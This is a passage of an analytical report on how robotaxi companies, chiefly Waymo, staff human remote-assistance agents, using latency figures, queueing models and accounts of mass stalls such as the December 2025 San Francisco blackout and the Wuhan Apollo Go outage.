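The extra delay has little effect on most advice because the agent's thinking takes much longer. Suppose an agent takes ten seconds to look at a scene and suggest a path. A cyclist riding at 15 mph covers about 67 metres in that time. If moving the agent to the Philippines adds 100 ms in each direction, the cyclist covers another 1.3 metres. Wherever the agent is, the scene has changed by the time the answer arrives, so the ADS has to check the path again.

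The March report's figure of 300 ms as a dangerous latency comes from research on remote driving by Neumeier and colleagues. In his letter of 3 February, Senator Edward J. Markey had described the same finding more mildly, writing that such latency "can reduce driving performance". His office also acknowledged in the report that no research or federal standard had identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

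The 300 ms figure is a poor guide when a stopped vehicle waits several seconds for an agent to supply a fact or a path. A remote driver constantly corrects the steering from the video, so each delay affects the next correction. An agent who confirms that cones close the left lane makes one decision, which will usually still be correct half a second later.

The delay matters more when the agent's instruction has to take effect at once. If a Motional agent tells a vehicle moving at 10 mph to stop, the vehicle travels about 1.7 metres during the 380 ms round trip, not counting the agent's reaction time. Motional reduces this risk by using remote help mainly when its vehicles are stationary or moving very slowly. The figure applies most directly to Tesla, because its agents can drive the vehicles remotely.

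Some of what an agent sees can also go out of date quickly. For example, an agent may see a police officer wave the car forward and answer "go" just as the officer raises a hand to stop it. A faster connection would help a little, but most of the risk comes from the seconds the agent spends deciding. The car could reduce this risk by rejecting answers based on video more than a few seconds old, much as May Mobility's system blocks expired commands.

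Waymo designs collision alerts to reach an agent faster, in about 100 ms, even though the car can pull over without waiting for a reply.

A failing connection is a bigger problem than a slow one. Waymo tells its agents to escalate a request if latency becomes significant, and its cars are designed to find a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable link. Markey's office takes such stops as a sign that the vehicles depend on timely human advice. That is fair for a car that cannot continue without an answer, though such a car is more likely to block a lane than to crash. A car stuck between other vehicles may have nowhere to pull over.

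## How many vehicles one remote agent can support

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. Its 3,000 vehicles drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That works out to about 43 vehicles per agent, but only if every vehicle was on the road and every agent was free to answer requests. The true workload per agent was probably about half that.

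### The working ratio at Waymo

At any moment some of the 3,000 cars are charging, in for cleaning or repair, or parked until demand picks up. Waymo doesn't publish how many are driving, but its mileage allows an estimate. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour, averaged over day and night. Covering that distance takes about 1,200 cars if they average 20 mph, including time at traffic lights, or about 2,000 if they average 12 mph. Each of the 70 agents had roughly 17 to 28 moving vehicles to support. Both speeds are assumptions, and with more freeway driving, fewer cars could cover the same mileage.

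The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on a single collision. Waymo hasn't disclosed how many team members are on duty at once. If there were ten, the other 60 agents would have had about 20 to 33 moving vehicles each.

A weekly average doesn't show how many moving vehicles each agent has at rush hour. McNamara wrote that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day and plans staffing from mileage projections, so more agents may be on duty when more cars are out. If the number of agents stayed at 70 while the cars drove one and a half times the average mileage, each agent would have about 26 to 43 moving vehicles.

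The number of agents on duty is much smaller than the number employed. An agent who works five nine-hour shifts covers 45 of the week's 168 hours, so keeping 70 agents on duty takes at least 260 employees, and more to cover holidays and training. A staff of 260 is one agent for every 11 or 12 vehicles in the fleet.

Waymo has not updated its figure of 70 agents on duty since February, although its fleet has grown to about 4,000 vehicles. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) put its paid trips at about 500,000 a week in August. Total mileage is less clear. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported about 50 million miles a quarter in October, or 3.8 million a week, slightly less than Waymo reported in February. That figure may cover an earlier period, since the company's California mileage was rising at the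 time. If each of the 4,000 cars drives as much as a Waymo did in February and only 70 agents are on duty, there are now about 23 to 38 moving vehicles per agent.

### How many requests 70 agents can answer

The same figures limit how often the cars can need an answer. An agent who spends 30 seconds on each request, without a break between them, can answer 120 an hour, so 70 agents can answer 8,400. The fleet drove about 23,800 miles in an hour, so if its cars had needed an answer more often than once every 2.8 miles on average, unanswered requests would have piled up.

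The 30-second figure is also an assumption. McNamara wrote only that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Agents can't work without pauses, so the table includes a case in which they are busy 70% of the time.

| Assumed handling time | Shortest average distance between answered requests, agents always busy | Same, agents busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1.4 miles | 2.0 miles |
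| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 4.0 miles |
| 60 seconds | 5.7 miles | 8.1 miles |
| 2 minutes | 11 miles | 16 miles |

These figures are limits rather than estimates. A fleet that needed an answer every 50 miles could employ the same 70 agents, who would spend most of their shifts waiting. The table leaves out requests that the ADS resolves by itself, because they take little or no agent time.

California's data suggest that long stops, at least, are much rarer than these limits allow. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a Waymo in the state between July and September 2026. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in that time, or about 206 miles per stop. The state's reporting rules define a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds. If Hubbard's count follows that definition, it leaves out every request that an agent answered quickly.

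Those stops average about 73 an hour over a 24-hour day. If each took an agent five minutes, they would keep only six agents busy at a time. California accounts for well over half of Waymo's mileage, so the whole fleet might need about ten agents. The other 60 or so on duty must have been answering shorter requests, checking cabins, handling collisions or standing by. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how they divided their time, because all seven companies declined to give Senator Markey's office their request rates.

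### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers had a formula for this kind of problem long before robotaxis carried passengers. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at once. It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention and how long the person needs for each interaction:

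fan-out = (time unaided ÷ time per interaction) + 1

Suppose a robotaxi drives for ten minutes between requests and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. While one car drives unaided, the agent has time to help 20 others, so the fan-out is 21. The added 1 in the formula is the car the agent is currently helping.

Twenty-one cars per agent is a useful upper limit but a poor guide to staffing, because it assumes that each request arrives just as the agent finishes the previous one. Real requests arrive at random. Three cars may send requests within a few seconds, or none may for two minutes, and the agent can't use that idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet.

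In a standard queueing calculation where both the unaided time and the handling time vary randomly around those averages, an agent with 21 cars is busy 87% of the time, and a car waits an average of 95 seconds before its 30 seconds of help. With ten cars, the average wait falls to 19 seconds. Whether an operations centre could accept the longer wait depends on where the cars are stopped, since it hardly matters in a car park but matters a good deal at a busy junction.

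### Why waiting grows near full use

Waymo's agents share one stream of requests instead of each looking after a fixed group of cars, which makes waits far shorter. The simplest model of such a pool is one the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests arrive independently at random, that handling times vary around an average, and that the next free agent takes the request that has waited longest.

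For a single agent, the average wait equals the handling time multiplied by the share of time the agent is busy and divided by the share of time the agent is free. If a task takes 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 seconds when the agent is busy 50% of the time and four and a half minutes when the agent is busy 90% of the time. The formula for larger pools is longer, but the wait still rises steeply as free time shrinks.

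| Share of time agents are busy | Average wait, one agent | Pool of 10 | Pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 minutes | 6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 20 seconds | 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 50 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 39 seconds |

All of these assume an average handling time of 30 seconds, and would double if that time doubled. A pool of 70 agents can apparently be busy 90% of the time with almost no waiting, because someone is nearly always about to finish. But just 10% more requests would make the pool busy 99% of the time and raise the average wait from one second to 39. A manager who judged the centre by its waiting times would see little sign of trouble until it was nearly full.

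Waymo's agents don't form a single pool, though, because they may answer only the types of request they are certified for. If ten of the 70 could suggest paths and were busy 90% of the time, a car that needed a path would wait 20 seconds on average, even while dozens of other agents sat idle. Path requests are also the most likely to come from a car that can't move. Training more agents to handle difficult requests might therefore shorten the worst waits more than hiring would.

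A few very long requests can also take up a lot of capacity. John Maddox, who directs safety strategy at Zoox, told Axios that when police activity in Las Vegas trapped some of the company's robotaxis, resolving the problem took about ten minutes even with remote help (*Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*, 2026). If one request in 100 takes ten minutes and the rest take 30 seconds, the average rises from 30 seconds to almost 36, and agents who would have been busy 80% of the time are busy 95% of the time.

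Companies also need spare agents in case a centre goes down. Waymo has four centres, and if one has an outage, it automatically moves the work to the other three. If the four were equal in size, the remaining agents could absorb the work without extra staff only if everyone had been busy less than 75% of the time. So a well-run centre should have agents idle for part of the day, and a very high ratio of vehicles to agents is not necessarily a good sign.

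Nalevanko wrote that Zoox tracks how busy its agents are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more agents, transfers sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available protects response times but means fewer rides. No other company told Markey that it does this, though others may.

### Research on staffing

Under a rule of thumb called square-root staffing, the spare capacity needed to keep waits short grows only with the square root of the workload. If requests keep 56 agents busy on average, a pool of 70 has 14 to spare. If the workload grows fourfold, enough to keep 224 agents busy, the centre needs about 28 to spare for similar service, or 252 agents in total rather than 280. Each agent can therefore support somewhat more vehicles in a larger fleet even if the software doesn't improve, but in this example the centre needs only 10% fewer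 agents than if the pool had also grown fourfold.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) found in *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* that this saving can disappear when many requests arrive at nearly the same moment, and they gave driverless vehicles as one example. Their analysis is mathematical and covers a general queue with many agents, not a particular robotaxi centre. As batches get larger, the number of agents has to grow in direct proportion to the batch size. The square-root rule therefore suits normal operation better than a day when one event stops many cars at once.

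In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2023) asked whether a company could use fewer than one human supervisor per vehicle when safety depends on supervision. They studied automated vehicles merging into traffic that included human drivers. Using queueing theory and cautious assumptions about how the other vehicles might move, they derived upper limits on the number of supervisors needed.

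A study of remotely supervised merges found that cooperation among automated vehicles could make supervision more reliable by orders of magnitude. Fewer supervisors were needed per vehicle as automated vehicles made up more of the traffic, because more of them could cooperate. The result is encouraging for remote supervision, but it doesn't transfer easily to Waymo, whose agents have no duty to supervise merges and whose cars still drive mostly among human drivers. The study also covers only one manoeuvre, whereas requests in an operations centre range from cabin checks to blocked streets.

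Neither paper gives a number of vehicles per agent that a company could adopt. Calculating one would require companies to publish how often their cars need an answer and how long each answer takes.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise came closest to publishing these numbers, after The New York Times reported on its remote staff in November 2023. According to a Hacker News comment quoting the newspaper, staff "intervened to assist the vehicles every two and a half to five miles". The Times also reported that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per vehicle, but this figure covered operations staff in general, not just remote staff.

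Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the mileage figure counted every session the cars started, whether or not they needed a person, and that the cars received remote assistance for 2% to 4% of their driving time. Cruise told CNBC that the cars started a session every four to five miles and that it had roughly one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles.

These numbers are fairly consistent with each other. At an assumed 12 mph, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to drive four to five miles, and 2% to 4% of that is 24 to 60 seconds. The average session would have lasted about that long, including those the car ended itself.

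Cruise staffed one remote agent for every 15 to 20 cars, fewer cars than the fan-out would allow. A car that needs help 4% of the time has a fan-out of 25, and one that needs it 2% of the time has a fan-out of 50. At Cruise's ratio, agents would have been in a session for between 30% and 80% of their time, which left them some time for requests that arrived together.

Waymo's estimated 17 to 28 moving vehicles per agent overlaps with Cruise's 15 to 20, though Waymo's headline figure of 43 is more than twice as high. A commenter on the same Hacker News page wrote that one agent for every 50 or 100 vehicles would put Waymo "far ahead" of Cruise, but Waymo's published figures don't support a lead of that size. At 17 to 28 vehicles per agent, each vehicle could have occupied an agent for up to 3.5% to 5.9% of its driving time, so the staffing figures alone don't rule out that Waymo's cars needed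 as much help as Cruise's.

Waymo's cars probably needed less help. Waymo has had more than two additional years to improve its software, and the California figures suggest that long stops are rare. This conclusion does not rest on the number of cars per agent.

### Other companies' ratios

Human Progress also considers Waymo far ahead, and compares its 70 agents with a Chinese rule that long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. Regulators have since relaxed the rule. The comparison is little evidence of how good the software is, because the regulators chose the ratio to protect traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and a company with excellent software would have had to employ just as many people.

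Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote agent for every 30 vehicles by the end of that year. This target has the same ambiguity as Waymo's 43 unless Pony.ai counts only vehicles on the road. There is no reliable current ratio for Baidu, whose remote operators may also drive vehicles remotely, which would take more time per vehicle.

Tesla has not disclosed how many agents watch its queue of requests, and its fleet was too small for a ratio to mean much. Electrek's estimates for June add up to about 26 active cars in three Texas cities. Tesla has remote agents in Austin and Palo Alto, so even one agent at each site would have meant only about 13 cars per agent. Any small fleet looks overstaffed by this measure, because someone has to be on duty even if the cars rarely need help.

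Zoox has not published a ratio either. Platform Aeronaut lists 935 rows of driverless stoppage data and 50,433 rows of driverless trips for Zoox in California in the second quarter of 2026. If each row is one event or one trip, Zoox had about 1.9 stops per 100 trips, compared with about four for Waymo in the following quarter. This doesn't show that Zoox's cars need less help, because a row may not correspond to a single event, and Zoox's trips may be shorter or on easier streets.

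### Whether the staff can stay the same size

At February's ratio, Waymo would need about 467 agents on duty for the 20,000 vehicles it plans to have by the end of 2027, or a little fewer because large pools are more efficient. McNamara expects the ratio to improve. The letter to Markey says that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that Waymo expects further reductions and will adjust staffing to match.

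The number of agents a fleet needs can be written as a product of a few quantities:

agents = miles per hour × answered requests per mile × hours per request ÷ share of time busy

For example, a fleet that drives 23,800 miles an hour, with one answered request every four miles and 30 seconds per request, needs about 71 agents if they are busy 70% of the time. As the fleet grows, the staff can stay the same size only if answered requests per mile fall as fast as the miles increase, or if agents answer faster. For 70 agents to support 20,000 vehicles, each driving as much as in February, answered requests per mile would have to fall by 85%. If they fell by half, Waymo would need about 233 agents.

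Waymo's growth in California shows how demanding this condition has been. Its cars drove 5.3 million miles there in the third quarter of 2024 and 17 million a year later, according to Platform Aeronaut. In the third quarter of 2026 they drove 33.3 million. To keep the number of answered requests constant, Waymo would have had to cut requests per mile by about 69% in the first year and another 49% in the second. The rate may well have fallen that fast, but "materially" could equally describe a drop of 20%.

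The latest figures are limited evidence, but they don't clearly show Waymo's cars needing less remote help per mile. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% while stops with remote help stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles, so the number of stops also rose by about 18%. Rides fell by 3%, so stops rose from about 3.3 to 4.0 per 100 rides. Hubbard concludes that remote help grows with miles driven rather than rides given. This means Waymo also pays for remote help while its cars drive empty, as they did for nearly half of their miles that quarter.

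Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and short requests might have become rarer while long stops did not. Waymo has acknowledged that some of the stops may not have needed an agent's help. Cars also began to return to freeways at the end of July and drove more miles without passengers. Both changes should, if anything, have reduced stops per mile, though driving in new territory could have increased them. Still, if a company's software were quickly reducing its need for help, the number of long stops would normally fall at least somewhat.

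#### Easy requests and hard ones

A drop in one kind of request doesn't always mean less work for remote agents. Static obstacles fell from about 90% of Motional's remote interactions to 6%, but these percentages don't show how the total changed. Suppose there were 1,000 interactions in 2022, with 900 about static obstacles and 100 about other things. If the number of other interactions stayed at 100, the total has since dropped to about 106. If the total is still 1,000, the other interactions have increased from 100 to 940.

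Either way, the average request has probably become harder. Suppose an agent needs 15 seconds for a static obstacle and a minute for anything else. The average handling time would have risen from about 20 seconds to 57, and Motional would have had to cut its requests by two-thirds to keep its agents' workload the same. Software improvements tend to remove the common, simple requests first, because developers have the most examples of them. Requests per mile may therefore fall faster than the agent hours needed to handle them.

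#### Learning from agents' answers

Motional trains on agent-reviewed plans to reduce requests across the whole fleet, according to Wempe. If this works, one agent's answer at one building site can prevent many later requests, and a larger fleet gathers such answers faster. This is the best argument that requests per mile will keep falling.

The benefit of training the software on agents' answers depends on the quality of those answers. If an agent approves a bad plan without looking closely, engineers may train the software to treat that plan as a good one. Rare situations also produce few answers to learn from. A thousand answers may settle most questions about cones, but a flooded underpass might come up only a few times a year. Motional has not reported how much of its drop in static obstacles came from this training and how much from other engineering work.

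A company can also reduce requests by letting its cars proceed without help in more situations. After the San Francisco power failure, Waymo told Axios that it wanted to identify places and times in which a car should proceed without a reply, for example at a junction where the traffic lights are out. The change has little downside where agents had nearly always said yes. But it reduces the agents' workload even if the software is no better at judging the scene, so a fall in requests per mile doesn't prove that the software has improved.

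#### The effect of new cities

Each new city could raise the request rate again, at least for a while. Each has its own road markings, emergency vehicles and habits, which the agents also have to learn. In The Star, Waymo and Koopman disagree about whether expansion exposes the cars to more unfamiliar situations. Waymo could settle the question by using the figures it already keeps for each city to show how the request rate changed in the months after launch.

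So far, new cities have probably had little effect on the total, because most cars are elsewhere. According to Herger, Nashville, Dallas, Orlando and Houston had roughly 300 vehicles between them in September 2026, compared with more than 2,600 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. If cars in new cities need help three times as often as the others, they raise the fleet's average rate by 20% when they make up a tenth of the fleet and double it when they make up half.

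The number of agents Waymo needs for its planned 20,000 cars depends partly on where it adds them. If most go to cities where it already operates, requests per mile could fall, because the cars will drive streets that the software and the agents have handled many times. If Waymo spreads them over dozens of new places, requests per mile might stay level or rise for a time, and the number of agents would have to grow about as fast as the fleet.

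## When many vehicles ask at once

Erlang's waiting-time formula assumes that cars need help independently of one another. That is roughly true on an ordinary day, since a blocked lane in Phoenix is unrelated to a double-parked van in Los Angeles. It is not true during a power cut. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if a junction where the traffic lights are out leads one car to ask for help, it will probably lead the next car to do the same.

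When traffic lights fail, some human drivers take turns at the junction, some edge out and some drive straight through. That may well be more dangerous, but they don't all wait for an answer from the same 70 people. A ratio such as 43 vehicles per agent doesn't show how the agents would cope if hundreds of cars sent them the same question on the same evening.

### The San Francisco power failure

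On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. That was nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Six weeks later, Waymo gave California's utilities commission a timeline of its operations that evening.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars pass them without notable trouble |
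| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to confirm dark junctions rise well above normal, and agents take longer to answer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall cars |
| 11 p.m. | The period that Waymo analysed ends |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

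Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 stoppage events, and in more than 96% the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to collect the car, including some cars that had already parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo did not explain why the trouble began five hours after the first lights failed. The sun set a few minutes before 5 p.m. that day, so darkness may have made the junctions harder to judge. Traffic had also become so bad that police were directing it at some junctions. Chinmay Jain, who leads Waymo's product work on driving behaviour, told San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 that the scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at dark lights had together caused the delays, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

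Waymo's first public account, a blog post titled *Autonomously navigating the real world*, came three days after that Saturday and stressed that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage event had happened at a dark signal, at least three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no stop of two minutes or more. That is a respectable record for the driving software, but a fleet that crosses most junctions smoothly can still cause serious trouble at the others. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos had crowded the junction outside an apartment building, where an Uber driver had to swerve between them.

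Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative told the utilities commission in January of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three of the 829 cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

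City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo when they needed cars moved. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the supervisors that staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one person had spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the delays both on the hotline and in answering its cars.

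### What a stoppage event measures

California's utilities commission set the 120-second threshold for a stoppage event in a 2024 decision. Under that decision, a stop counts only if the vehicle "cannot proceed" without outside help, such as an answer from a remote agent. The measure is the number of stops rather than the number of cars, and a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one.

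Several accounts of the blackout give the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) also counts stops as cars. Only 829 Waymos entered the area, so they averaged about two stops each, and some may have had none.

Waymo objects that the measure also counts stops caused by ordinary traffic. A car can log a stoppage event while waiting behind another stationary vehicle or at a congested merge, so the company argues that the total is "not indicative" of its effect on traffic that day.

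Ordinary stops probably don't explain most of the 1,593 events, though the objection has some merit because the power failure caused heavy traffic for everyone. The events averaged about 145 an hour in one part of one city. In the summer of 2026, when Waymo's fleet was larger, its cars averaged about 73 stops an hour with remote help across all of California. The two counts may follow slightly different rules, and afternoons and evenings are busier than an average hour. Even so, the third of San Francisco that lost power seems to have produced about as many long stops as the whole state would at a busy time.

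The durations of the stops would measure the harm better than their number does. The commission had asked how long the cars stood still before anyone corrected the problem, and Waymo answered with the count and the 120-second threshold. At the March hearing, the company again declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It had at first withheld the count too, as a trade secret. It released the count at the end of January but still claimed that other stoppage data was confidential.

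### A model of the surge

A rough calculation shows how a pool of agents that normally answers in seconds can start taking minutes. Suppose all 829 cars are in the blackout area at once, 70 agents are free to help them, and each car drives for an average of five minutes before it reaches a junction where it needs an answer. While a car waits for that answer, it can't reach another junction, so it sends no new requests.

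If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 busy agents finish 140 requests a minute. Each of those cars then drives for five minutes, so about 700 cars are driving at any moment. Another 70 are being helped, and the remaining 59 wait. The agents finish 59 requests in about 25 seconds, so each car waits about that long.

If each request takes 60 seconds, the agents finish only 70 a minute. At that rate, about 350 cars are driving while 409 wait, each for nearly six minutes.

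| Agents free for San Francisco | Handling time | Cars driving | Cars with an agent | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 seconds | 700 | 70 | 59 | 25 seconds |
| 70 | 60 seconds | 350 | 70 | 409 | 5 minutes 51 seconds |
| 35 | 30 seconds | 350 | 35 | 444 | 6 minutes 21 seconds |

When the handling time doubles, the queue becomes seven times as long. If agents took 27 seconds instead of 30, there would be almost no queue. Erlang's formula predicts this steep rise when agents are busy nearly all the time, but here waits grow for the whole fleet at once.

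A blackout could easily lengthen the handling time. An agent can quickly confirm that a traffic light is out at an empty junction, but at a crowded one the agent may also have to work out whether a police officer is waving the car forward or whether the cross traffic is taking turns. The requests probably got harder around the time they became more frequent.

All the inputs except the 829 cars are assumptions. Waymo has published neither the handling time nor the rate of requests that evening. The 829 cars came and went over 11 hours, and Waymo had begun to recall some of them at 3 p.m., so fewer were there at the peak. But the figure of 70 agents is for all of Waymo's cities, and those agents also had to help cars in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The model also has one agent for every 12 cars, which is many more agents per car than Waymo usually has.

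The stoppage count is a loose check on the model. With a handling time of 60 seconds, nearly every request would lead to a stop of more than two minutes, and the fleet would have about 4,200 stoppages an hour, enough to reach the count of 1,593 in 23 minutes. With a handling time of 30 seconds, the average stop would last under a minute, and few would last long enough to count. Conditions that evening were probably somewhere between these cases, or reached the worse one only briefly.

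### Whether the agents were the bottleneck

Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

Waymo's account mostly supports this. The company wrote that it set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. A check that causes little trouble with 50 cars on the road can cause a great deal with 800, and the company could have worked that out before the lights failed. It also kept offering rides for nearly an hour after requests from its cars began to exceed the normal level. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company did not cancel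 trips at once because it tries to get riders to their destinations. Waymo had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when power would return, which were too optimistic.

Management and software are harder to separate than Koopman's phrase suggests. The cars waited because Waymo had designed them to wait, and one of its main remedies was to change what the software does at a dark traffic light. A company can fix a backlog by hiring more agents or by programming the cars to send fewer requests.

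Lost mobile connections may instead explain some of the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. A car without a connection would have been stuck however many agents were free. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson blamed the outage's scale and its "impact on local connectivity" for some of the delays, in a statement reproduced in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. The filing to the commission attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests and doesn't mention connectivity.

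Soon after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered both explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and added a third, that the ADS might have refused everything the agents proposed. The later figures make that unlikely as a general explanation, because almost all the cars drove on in the end. They are also evidence against a complete loss of communications, though not against a slow or patchy network. The backlog was probably the main cause, and a poor connection may have made it worse.

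Smith also suggested that companies manage their queues badly. If a system takes requests in the order they arrive, an agent may answer one from a car that can't move because another Waymo is in front of it. The answer may be useless by the time the road clears, so the car has to send another request. If this happened to one answer in five, the number of cars waiting in the model with a 30-second handling time would rise from 59 to about 199, even with agents working at the same speed.

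Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described the same problem in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). He said that when several Waymos drive one behind another and the leader gets confused, the cars behind it become "paperweights". An agent who frees the first car may free the whole line. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a kind of triage system for its operational problems, but it has not explained how the system ranks cars.

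### Other mass stalls

Robotaxis have stopped in groups several times, but agents were not always the scarce resource.

#### Cruise in 2022 and 2023

Before California approved full commercial service in August 2023, San Francisco's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic. The best-known cases of several cars stopping together involved Cruise. In June 2022 a group of its cars blocked a San Francisco street late at night, reportedly after losing contact with a company server. In August 2023 about ten stopped in North Beach while a music festival drew crowds elsewhere in the city, and Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network.

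On those accounts, Cruise's problem was the connection, not the number of agents. None of them could help a car they couldn't reach.

#### Baidu in Wuhan

The largest stall outside the United States happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026) gives the time of the first reports as 8:57 p.m. and the size of Baidu's fleet in the city as more than 1,000 vehicles. According to Reuters (2026), a traffic police officer said that at least 100 had stalled, and the police blamed a "system failure".

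Some of the cars stopped in the fast lanes of elevated ring roads, and other vehicles rear-ended a few of them. The police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. After half an hour, the car played an automated message citing a "network issue".

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that so many cars stopping together suggested a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems more than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states as fact that the cars stopped where they were because they lost their link to the cloud. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause when it partly restarted the service in outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*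 (2026).

If Zhu is right, more remote agents would not have prevented the stall. But Baidu also seems to have had too few people to deal with it. One student needed 30 minutes to reach customer service, and help never came, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). FintecDaily quotes another passenger who waited ten minutes, pressed the emergency button and got an answer within seconds. In Wang's account, the car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. So at least some calls were getting through, and faster answers might have shortened some of the waits.

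Tech Brew compares the failures in Wuhan and San Francisco and traces both to systems shared across each fleet. The comparison is fair, but the shared systems failed differently. Waymo's cars were mostly waiting for overloaded remote staff, while Baidu's had probably lost contact with the systems that support them.

#### San Francisco on 4 July 2026

Waymo had trouble in San Francisco again on 4 July, after it had dealt with the causes of the blackout. Large crowds came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymos became stuck in and around the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reported that more than 30 of them blocked the only parking area for the show for hours.

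Koopman told ABC7 that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at the same time. His warning is reasonable for such events in general, but nobody has shown that a shortage of agents caused this one. Many people in the area had lost mobile service, so the cars may have lost it too. The bridge closure left fewer ways out, and Waymo confirmed that some of its cars ran out of battery in the traffic, which a remote agent can only address by sending a tow truck.

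Waymo blamed extreme congestion, while Uber blamed Waymo, whose stalled cars had blocked Edie Road, a connecting road in the Presidio. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that, according to Uber, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 p.m., about twice as many as during a busy air show the previous autumn. These figures don't show who slowed the traffic, and Uber competes with Waymo. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, probably gave the most accurate explanation when he called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

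### Remedies and their limits

Waymo had introduced some of its remedies within six weeks of the blackout. One is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so staff can react sooner. It does not increase the number of requests they can handle. In December the requests did not surge until about 5 p.m., so this alert could have given staff at most 55 minutes before Waymo suspended service. An alert based on the lights themselves could have gone off at noon, but it would also go off for many small outages that the fleet can handle.

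#### Asking less

The blackout marking described earlier reduces the number of requests. Suppose it halves the rate, so that a car drives for ten minutes between requests instead of five. In the model with 70 agents and a 60-second handling time, the number of cars waiting falls from 409 to 59, and the average wait falls from nearly six minutes to 51 seconds.

This is probably Waymo's most effective preparation for another power failure, but it removes some human checks at junctions that are more dangerous than usual. Waymo has not published how often its agents answered "no" at dark traffic lights in December, a figure that would show how much safety those checks provided.

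The marking also works only for a problem that Waymo has foreseen. On 4 July the traffic lights were working, so telling the cars about a blackout would not have helped. An earthquake might knock out traffic lights, close bridges, and leave rubble and people in the road, and the cars might need help with all of these at once.

#### More agents

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood concluded after the March hearing that Waymo needed more staff and the ability to bring in a much larger workforce in emergencies. In the model with a 60-second handling time, keeping up with 829 cars would take about 138 agents, roughly twice as many as Waymo has on duty worldwide.

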